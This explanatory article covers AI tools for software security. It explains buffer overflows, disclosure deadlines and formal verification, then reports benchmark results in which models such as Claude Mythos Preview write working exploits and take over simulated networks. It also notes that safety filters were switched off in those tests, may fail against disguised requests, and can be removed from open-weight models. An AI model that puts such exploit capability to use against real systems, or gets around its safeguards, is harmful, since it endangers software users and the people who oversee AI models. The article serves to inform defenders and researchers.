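# AI tools for software security and their use by attackers and defenders

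## Vulnerabilities, patches and proofs: the background

AI tools for software security are AI models, and programs built around them, that search software for flaws, repair them, write attacks that exploit them, or help prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind. People did all of this work before AI, more slowly and with simpler tools. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes that let someone make a program do what its owner did not intend, such as hand over stored passwords or run a stranger's commands. Willis (2025), who writes for Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, says hardly anyone now disputes that every moderately complex system contains vulnerabilities.

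Attackers and defenders look for the same vulnerabilities, so much depends on who finds one first and how long the patch takes to reach affected machines. Mathematical proof could avoid this race by showing that software is free of certain kinds of mistake, provided they can be defined exactly. Proofs take a lot of work, however, and can still miss some flaws.

Writers on security use several of their terms loosely. In the narrow sense they mean:

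| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend |
| Exploit | a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities |
| Zero-day | a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so that no patch exists |
| N-day | a vulnerability already public, usually with a patch that many users have not installed |
| Patch gap | the time between the release of a patch and its installation on a given machine |
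| Maintainer | a person or team responsible for a piece of software, often an unpaid volunteer |
| Coordinated disclosure | telling maintainers of a vulnerability privately and publishing details only after a set time |
| Memory-safety bug | an error in which a program reads or writes memory it should not |
| Fuzzing | running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail |
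| Formal verification | proving mathematically that a program meets a specification on every possible input |
| Specification | a precise statement of what a program must and must not do |
| Proof checker | a program that mechanically tests whether each step of a proof is valid |
| Trusted computing base | everything a proof assumes to be correct without proving it |
| AI agent | an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a compiler |
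| Open-weight model | an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run |
| Dual use | the property of a tool that the same ability serves both protection and harm |
| Self-improvement | the use of AI systems to produce better AI systems, with less and less human work |

### From a coding mistake to an attack

A program keeps its data in memory, which is in effect a long row of numbered cells. To read text from outside, such as a user's name, it sets aside a group of cells called a buffer. Suppose a programmer reserves 64 cells and writes code that copies the name into them, character by character, until the name ends. In an older language such as C, nothing stops the copying at the last cell unless the programmer has written a check. An 80-character name would fill the buffer and overwrite whatever is in the next 16 cells, which is called a buffer overflow. The flaw can go unnoticed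 for years because real names are short.

The harm a buffer overflow can do depends on what the neighboring memory holds. If it holds the color of a window, the window changes color. If it records whether the user is an administrator, an attacker may be able to gain administrator access. If it holds the address of the instruction that the program will run next, an attacker who controls that address can redirect the program. CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, distinguishes overflows on the stack (where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running) from overflows on the heap (from which it takes memory on request). Either can corrupt or expose data, crash the program or let an attacker run code.

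The alert calls these bugs "unforgivable defects" because the remedies are decades old. Memory-safe languages manage memory for the programmer and prevent the whole class of bugs. But rewriting old code is a large effort, and a safe program that calls an unsafe library inherits the library's bugs. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts memory-safety bugs at 70% of all security vulnerabilities. That share almost certainly varies, since many programs use languages that rule such bugs out. The other vulnerabilities include faulty cryptography and login checks that an attacker can bypass, and no choice of language removes those.

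A vulnerability exists in the code, but a person or a machine has to build an exploit for it, which may take a lot of work. Many programs place a known value, called a canary, just past a buffer and halt if it changes. To exploit a buffer overflow, an attacker may then need a second vulnerability, such as one that leaks the contents of memory, and must combine the two. Some bugs are of little use to an attacker. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives the example of certain crashes in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, where the attacker can only stop the program. A count of bugs is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks they make possible.

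### The life of one vulnerability

Suppose a free image-decoding library contains an overflow of this kind, and a phone maker has built the library into its phones. A researcher finds the bug years after a programmer introduced it, and it is a zero-day until the maintainers know about it. The researcher reproduces the failure, judges its severity, checks that nobody has already fixed it, and reports it privately to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company's effort to secure widely used software, describes the same sequence for bugs that the company's models find. The maintainers confirm the report, write a patch, and release a new version.

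Along the way the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, an identifier in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The records are terse. CIRCL's *CWE-122 Heap-based Buffer Overflow*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response center, reproduces a July 2026 record on a flaw in Microsoft Word. The record consists largely of a title, dates, and a one-sentence warning that an unauthorized attacker could use a heap overflow to run code. The same page lists 5,288 vulnerabilities of that class.

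The phone remains open to attack until its maker adds the new version of the library to its own software and ships an update, and the owner installs it. Willis calls the delay before the maker ships the update the "upstream patch gap" and reports, from Project Zero's work on chips and their drivers, that it considerably prolongs the life of a vulnerability.

Attackers have an opportunity to exploit a flaw at every stage. They may know of it before it is reported, when no patch is available, or find it independently between the report and the patch. Once the patch is released, they can compare the old version with the new one to see where the mistake was. Silvanovich argues that language models have made this comparison so quick that "zero patch-to-exploitation time" is a reasonable, if imperfect, assumption about attackers. Later, attackers can use the published details, which often include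 proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw.

Two counts of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities seem to contradict each other. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, looked at 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks and found a median of 272 days from publication to confirmation. Confirmation came on or before the day of publication for 12.9% of the flaws and more than a year after it for 46.9%.

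Neither figure deserves much weight alone. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its 91% presumably covers only flaws that it saw under attack, since attackers have ignored many flaws for which demonstration code exists. Heaton's dates are when CISA confirmed an attack, which may be long after the first one, and CISA entered many older flaws when it opened the catalogue in late 2021. Still, the two counts are compatible. Attackers exploit some flaws immediately and keep using old ones for years because some machines remain unpatched.

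### How long details stay secret

Coordinated disclosure sets a deadline after which a researcher publishes a flaw, whether or not the maintainer has fixed it. Publishing at once would help attackers exploit the flaw before a patch exists, but waiting until the maintainer is ready could delay publication indefinitely while others find the same flaw. The long-standing convention, as Anthropic describes it, is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Under that rule, a flaw found and reported on March 1 becomes public on May 30 if nobody fixes it, or around May 4 if a patch appears on March 20.

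In November 2026 Project Zero and then Anthropic, both prominent finders of vulnerabilities, shortened their disclosure periods within four days of each other. Anthropic published its change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| Policy | Deadline after the report | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
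| Project Zero, from November 13, 2026 | 90 days | none |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | none |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | none |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days |

Anthropic and Project Zero give the same main reason. Ninety days made sense when people could expect a flaw to stay private for months, but now if one AI model can find a bug, another probably will too. Anthropic already sees more of this rediscovery. Project Zero also has a practical reason. It finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

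The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised good objections. If the deadline passes before a patch is ready, disclosure gives attackers information they can use. A strict deadline may also push a vendor to fix bugs with deadlines before worse bugs without them, and a vendor that sees no hope of meeting the deadline may stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the period in steps. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* instead allows exceptions, with a 14-day extension where a maintainer is making progress and a seven-day target for flaws already under attack.

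The two policies differ on severity. Anthropic gives maintainers less time to fix the worst flaws. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much damage a flaw does but has no bearing on whether attackers will find it. This argument is sound but incomplete, since maintainers with limited time still have to choose what to fix first, and the damage a flaw could do matters to that choice.

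### Looking for bugs

The 64-cell buffer is a convenient test of the main ways of searching for vulnerabilities. A human reviewer reads the copying code and notices that a check is missing. Good reviewers find subtle mistakes this way, but they are few and they get tired. In static analysis, a program examines the code without running it. It can warn that a name of any length may reach a fixed-length buffer. It may give the same warning when a check exists in another file but the tool fails to connect it to the copying code, and developers who see too many false alarms stop looking at the warnings.

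Fuzzing tests a program without anyone having to read its code. The fuzzer runs the program millions of times with long names, empty names and garbage as input, and watches for failures. An overflow of one or two memory cells may cause no visible failure, so developers often test a special build of the program that checks memory accesses and reports bad ones. CISA recommends this and notes that it catches many memory-safety bugs but not all. These checks can only find errors in code that a test runs.

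An AI model reads code more like a human reviewer. It can use names, comments and documentation to work out what the programmer meant, so it can find code that runs without error but does the wrong thing, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss. As an agent, it can also build the program and test whether a suspected bug is real. Testing matters because models produce plausible reports of bugs that don't exist, and maintainers have had to sort through large numbers of them. The method still works at scale. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects.

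### Testing and proof

None of these searches can prove that no flaws remain. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers and returns the distance between them has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, because each number has 2⁶⁴ possible values. A billion computers, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this argument half a century ago with a much smaller machine. His *On the reliability of programs* considers a computer with 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 30,000 years. The machine can perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, and a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. The chance of error also grows with the number of components. If each of N components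 is right with probability p, independently of the others, all N are right with probability pᴺ. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that probability is 37%.

Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can prove a function correct when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. For example, a function that takes two 8-bit inputs has only 65,536 possible input pairs, which a computer can test almost instantly.

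When there are too many inputs to try, a property can still be proved by reasoning about the code. Suppose the distance function subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and someone wants to know that the order of the inputs makes no difference. Each of the 2¹²⁸ possible pairs falls into one of three cases. If the first number is larger, both orders subtract the second from it. If the second is larger, both orders subtract the first from it. If the numbers are equal, both orders give zero.

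### What it means to sort a list

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to write down what correct means, which is harder than it looks. The standard classroom example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious but insufficient specification is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order, and so does a function that always returns 0, 0, 0.

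*Week 7*, a chapter of an online programming course, therefore adds a second clause: the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the requirement on the number of times, a function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The second clause is not enough alone either, since a function that reverses 3, 1, 2 to give 2, 1, 3 satisfies it, but the result is not in order. The full specification of a sorting function f is that, for every list x, f(x) is in order and is a rearrangement of x.

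A short proof shows that insertion sort always returns the same numbers in order. The method takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and puts the number back in front of the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. *Week 9*, from a related course text, proves that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list in order, and that it adds that number and changes nothing else. The rest of the proof is by induction. The empty list is already sorted. If the method works for every list of some length, it also works for lists one item longer, because it sorts the shorter remainder correctly and the insertion then keeps the list in order and adds back only the number that was removed. So the method works for lists of every length.

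Even people who teach the subject can easily miss omissions in a specification. *Week 7* also proves a theorem about a function that puts two numbers in order. The theorem requires the first output to be no larger than the second and to be one of the two inputs. It places no other condition on the second output, so a function that returned its first input twice would pass. The chapter's function is correct, but the theorem does not prove that it is. Specifications for working software have similar problems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

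### What a proof rests on

The specification is the first thing to examine in any claim of verified software, because a proof covers only the properties the specification states. For example, a sorting function could take a century to finish and still meet both clauses above. For security, people often prove something much narrower than full correctness, such as that a program never accesses memory outside its buffers. This is easier to state, but proving it doesn't rule out other kinds of mistakes.

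The second thing is the model of the program. For existing code, this is usually a mathematical description, which may differ from what the machine runs. The C standard is written in English and leaves some cases undefined, such as what happens when a signed number grows too large, so two compilers can translate the same line differently. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates a large part of C correctly, narrows this gap, but it does not remove buffer overflows already in the source code.

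Proofs about programs are long and tedious, and human readers would miss errors in them, so a program called a proof checker checks every step. If the checker is sound, it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. The checker is part of the trusted computing base, along with the hardware and anything else the proof relies on without verifying, which may include the compiler and the operating system. Verification makes this base much smaller than the whole system but cannot eliminate it.

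Dijkstra wanted programmers to let program and proof "grow hand in hand", since proving a program after writing it only adds to their burden. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, from the US defense research agency DARPA, likewise presents formal methods as a way of designing software and contrasts them with testing existing code. Most of the world's software was not developed this way, and proofs have taken a lot of work even for small systems. The original proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years.

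### The same first step

In software security, dual use means that repairing a vulnerability and attacking it begin with the same work, which is finding it. Defenders also write exploits to show that a bug is real and urgent. CrowdStrike's researchers point out that when defenders publish this demonstration code, it gives attackers a starting point.

An attacker then needs only one usable flaw on one unpatched machine, while the defender has to patch every machine. However, developers can search their software before anyone else has a copy and fix what they find before any user is exposed. Proof favors the defender most, since a proof that a program has no buffer overflows is of little help to someone looking for one. But attempts at proof also uncover attacks. While TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects web traffic, was still a draft, formal verification helped researchers find a way to impersonate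 a client, which an attacker with the same tools could also have found.

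## Claude Mythos Preview: one model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities

Finding a vulnerability is the first part of an attack, and until early 2026 AI models rarely got much further. That March, Anthropic judged its Claude Opus 4.6 model much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that did both well, and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of Anthropic's own tests.

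### What the model found

Anthropic's older security tests used public vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of these tests, but a model can pass them by reproducing answers from its training data. The researchers therefore had it look for zero-days, which could not have been in that data.

Each run took place in a container, an isolated environment without internet access, which held a program and its source code. The model received a short, general request to find a vulnerability. Working as an agent, it read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and either wrote a bug report or concluded that it had found nothing. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then checked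 the reports and threw out bugs that were real but unimportant.

The researchers focused on memory-safety bugs, partly because a testing tool can confirm them automatically, which removes most of the doubt about whether a model has invented a bug. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

The oldest bug Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the better guide to the cost.

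Two other finds show how much bugs can vary in their value to an attacker. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed for years. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit. The other was in software that runs virtual machines for cloud services. Its programmers used a memory-safe language, but code that controls hardware has to switch off some of the language's protections, and the bug was in code of that kind. Mythos Preview tried and failed to write a working exploit for it.

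The model also reported thousands of other bugs that it rated high or critical. Anthropic hired security contractors to check the reports before sending them to maintainers. In the 198 reports they had reviewed by April, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% and came within one level of it in 98%. This agreement is useful because maintainers with more reports than time need ratings they can trust. But Anthropic sends contractors only the bugs that the model considers most severe, so the figures are little help in estimating how often it underrates a serious one.

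Outsiders could check few of these findings in April, because fewer than 1% of them had patches and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, for some of the unreleased documents. Once a document is released, readers can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April.

### Why exploits mattered more

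An exploit usually has to get past other defenses besides canaries. Modern systems place data at unpredictable addresses and run risky code in a sandbox, which limits what that code can reach. Few people can write exploits that defeat several such defenses, and it takes them a long time, which is partly why many known vulnerabilities go unexploited.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. They were most concerned that it could turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. The model also reduced the skill a user needed. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for an exploit that would let them run code on a remote machine, and found a working one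 in the morning.

Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview most directly on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Anthropic asked each model to write exploits for these vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it gained control of some of the processor's registers, which is close to a working exploit. These counts include repeated exploits of the same bug, and the models attacked the engine on its own, without the further defenses of a complete browser.

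In another internal test, the models also had to find the bugs. The test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst failure a model could cause on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs.

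### Three outside tests

When Anthropic announced the model, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. Two appeared within weeks.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can exploit 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the source code, a description of the bug and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the bug itself. The test measures how far the model gets through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. V8's normal defenses stay on, including a sandbox that confines the damage to one region of memory. A program grades every step. For example, it checks whether a model can read protected memory by placing a new random number there and requiring the model to report it. Each model has three attempts per bug and 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is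 one round of thinking and one action.

Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 bugs. None of the eight publicly available models in the same test did so on any bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step but the last on one bug, and completed that step too when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Opus 4.7 gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 bugs but never escaped it. Many of the failed attempts ended before reaching the turn limit, so a higher limit would probably not have let the other models match Mythos Preview.

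Mythos Preview exploited these bugs fairly cheaply. Each attempt cost $204 on average, so its 123 attempts cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each bug it exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these bugs.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of software, with 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, but no patch. It has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have, and proves its success by retrieving a secret that only such code can reach. An AI judge then checks that it used the intended vulnerability. The researchers first ran the test with standard defenses off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. The table gives the number of exploits with the defenses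 off and on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

Standard defenses stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and all of those from Opus 4.6. They are still worth having, though they no longer stop every automated attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, gives the benchmark designers' estimate that only 60–70% of the 898 bugs can lead to such an attack, so the totals understate what the models can do. By that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of the possible targets in a single attempt at each.

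Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself and gave the model an extra file of instructions, and GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel. Mythos Preview also retrieved secrets 69 times, and GPT-5.5 90 times, through a vulnerability other than the one they were given. These attempts did not count as successes, but in many of them the model found a second vulnerability unprompted and exploited it within the time limit.

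The British government's AI Security Institute ran the third test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden text. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. The institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover, that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

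The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, of which there are many, once someone has given it access.

### A by-product of better coding

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at writing patches.

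This is plausible, since writing an exploit is a form of programming. It requires understanding exactly what code does, rather than what its author meant it to do, and the persistence to revise a plan through many failures. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. That looks more like a difference in persistence than in knowledge of security tricks.

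The claim is hard to check, however, because only Anthropic knows how it trained the model. A model could also pick up these skills without being "explicitly" trained in them, because any large collection of text and code contains a great deal about security. General progress does not always make a model better at attacks, either. Opus 4.7 wrote 7 exploits in ExploitGym, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often labeled a bug unexploitable early and stopped.

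If Anthropic is right, a model that becomes good enough at understanding and repairing large programs will also learn most of what it needs to attack them, so a developer cannot get a purely defensive model by leaving security out of its training. Removing the model's ability to write exploits after training, even if someone could do so without harming its other skills, would make it worse at defense, because a working exploit is the best evidence that a reported bug is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits.

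Developers can still try to control how people use the skill. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the companies' safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action. The test used plain requests, so it doesn't show how well the filters would work against a user who disguised the purpose. Such filters also block defenders who ask for an exploit to test a patch, unless the company has approved them in advance. They don't prevent misuse of open-weight models, since anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards.

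### The dispute over smaller models

A week after the announcement, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He accepted that the new models wrote effective exploits without human help, but pointed out that the security company AISLE had found the same vulnerabilities with older, cheaper models. He argued that defenders therefore had an advantage for the moment, because it is easier for an AI to find a bug in order to fix it than to find and exploit it. By June he had gone further. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true", and objected that Anthropic would not release its data. The objection is fair, but the missing data also makes his own claim hard to establish.

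AISLE's evidence comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder, Stanislav Fort. He gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code that contained two of Anthropic's showcase bugs. All eight found the first, a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD. One was so small that it cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill for AI models). The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug was harder. One small model explained it in full, another in part, and a third classified the code as secure. The models' rankings changed so much from task to task that Fort calls AI's security ability "jagged". He concludes that success depends mainly on the system that chooses the code for a model to examine and checks the results.

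Fort acknowledges that the models received the faulty function itself, often with a hint about what to consider, whereas Mythos Preview started from a whole program. He also acknowledges that the models had no tools and that he did not ask them to build a working exploit. He argues that a good system narrows the search to small pieces of code anyway.

The most damaging reply concerned false positives. After Fort published, a reader gave one of the small models the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the patched code through several models, three times each, and added the results to his article. Of the six models with a full set of runs, only one recognized the patched code as safe every time, and three got it wrong every time. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* calculated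 that the six had found the real bug in all 18 runs but had also reported a false one in 12 of 18 runs on the patched code.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a serious bug. A model that catches all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions will produce about 6,700 reports, of which 10 are right. Recently patched functions are probably more likely than most to be flagged by mistake, so the rate on ordinary code should be lower. But even at 1% there would be ten false reports for every true one, and someone would have to check them all. Fort accepts the point and takes it as further evidence that the surrounding system matters.

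*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), describes a test closer to Anthropic's own method. The security company Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tools and the files that contained the two bugs, then asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either bug, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD bug with a cheap model inside a fuller system, but did not claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD one. The essay also notes that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Mythos.

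Results from working software are mixed. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier AI tools. In a reply to the essay, Fort says AISLE later found six more. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. AISLE uses a range of models, so these results are good evidence that a defender can do without Mythos Preview, but not that a small model is enough. Firefox's developers, however, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and credited 271 of them to Mythos Preview.

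Even the Firefox figure does not show how much better the model is at finding bugs, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models with that budget might have found many of the same bugs. Epoch AI therefore leaves the question open and sees the clearest gains for defenders in fewer false alarms and better severity ratings. It has no such doubt about exploits. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. So the skeptics have a reasonable case about finding bugs, but little of their evidence concerns exploits, which were Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model.

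### Where later models stand

GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's first result on "The Last Ones", completing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview's first result came from an early version of the model. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Anthropic's Mythos 5 followed in June and was only modestly better at security tasks.

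By the end of the year, the AI Security Institute needed a much harder test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, by routes the designers had not intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also cautions that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless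 told organizations to reassess their resilience.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. This result is consistent with the institute's July estimate that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on such tasks. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

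## Project Glasswing and automatic repair: finding outpaces fixing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before others had one as capable. That head start lasted about seven months, if it ended with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Six weeks into the project, Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than by finding them.

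Outsiders can follow only part of this work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without saying how they found a flaw. But Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. The table tracks the candidates that Anthropic had collected by November 2, 2026.

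| Stage | Findings | Share of an earlier stage | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates | 17% |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers, by either route | 5,087 | see below | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of reports | 1.7% |

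Outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the 5,087 reports, which is 31% of the 6,009 findings those firms judged valid. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, nearly two-thirds of the reports, directly to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that these may contain false positives.

The 12% of reported vulnerabilities with a known patch is a better measure of repair than the 1.7% in the last row, which is a share of all candidates, including some 28,000 that nobody outside Anthropic has yet reviewed or received. On May 22, when Anthropic first published these counts, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. That share has since doubled, but the number of reported vulnerabilities without a known patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over the 164 days between the two counts, the totals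 grew by about 21 reports and 3 patches a day.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure period, Anthropic had probably missed some patches, and maintainers already had more work than they could do. By November, the first reason no longer applied to some high- and critical-severity reports. Anthropic acknowledged that these had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

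### What "valid" and "patched" mean

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if an outside firm has reproduced it and concluded that it is real. Because Anthropic relies on the firms' verdicts, which come before the maintainers', the count includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because ordinary use never reaches the faulty code. It calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

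The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, applied a stricter standard to a batch of findings. In late October they joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. On November 5 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team he leads judged 5 to be low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 not to be bugs, and 1 to be completely wrong.

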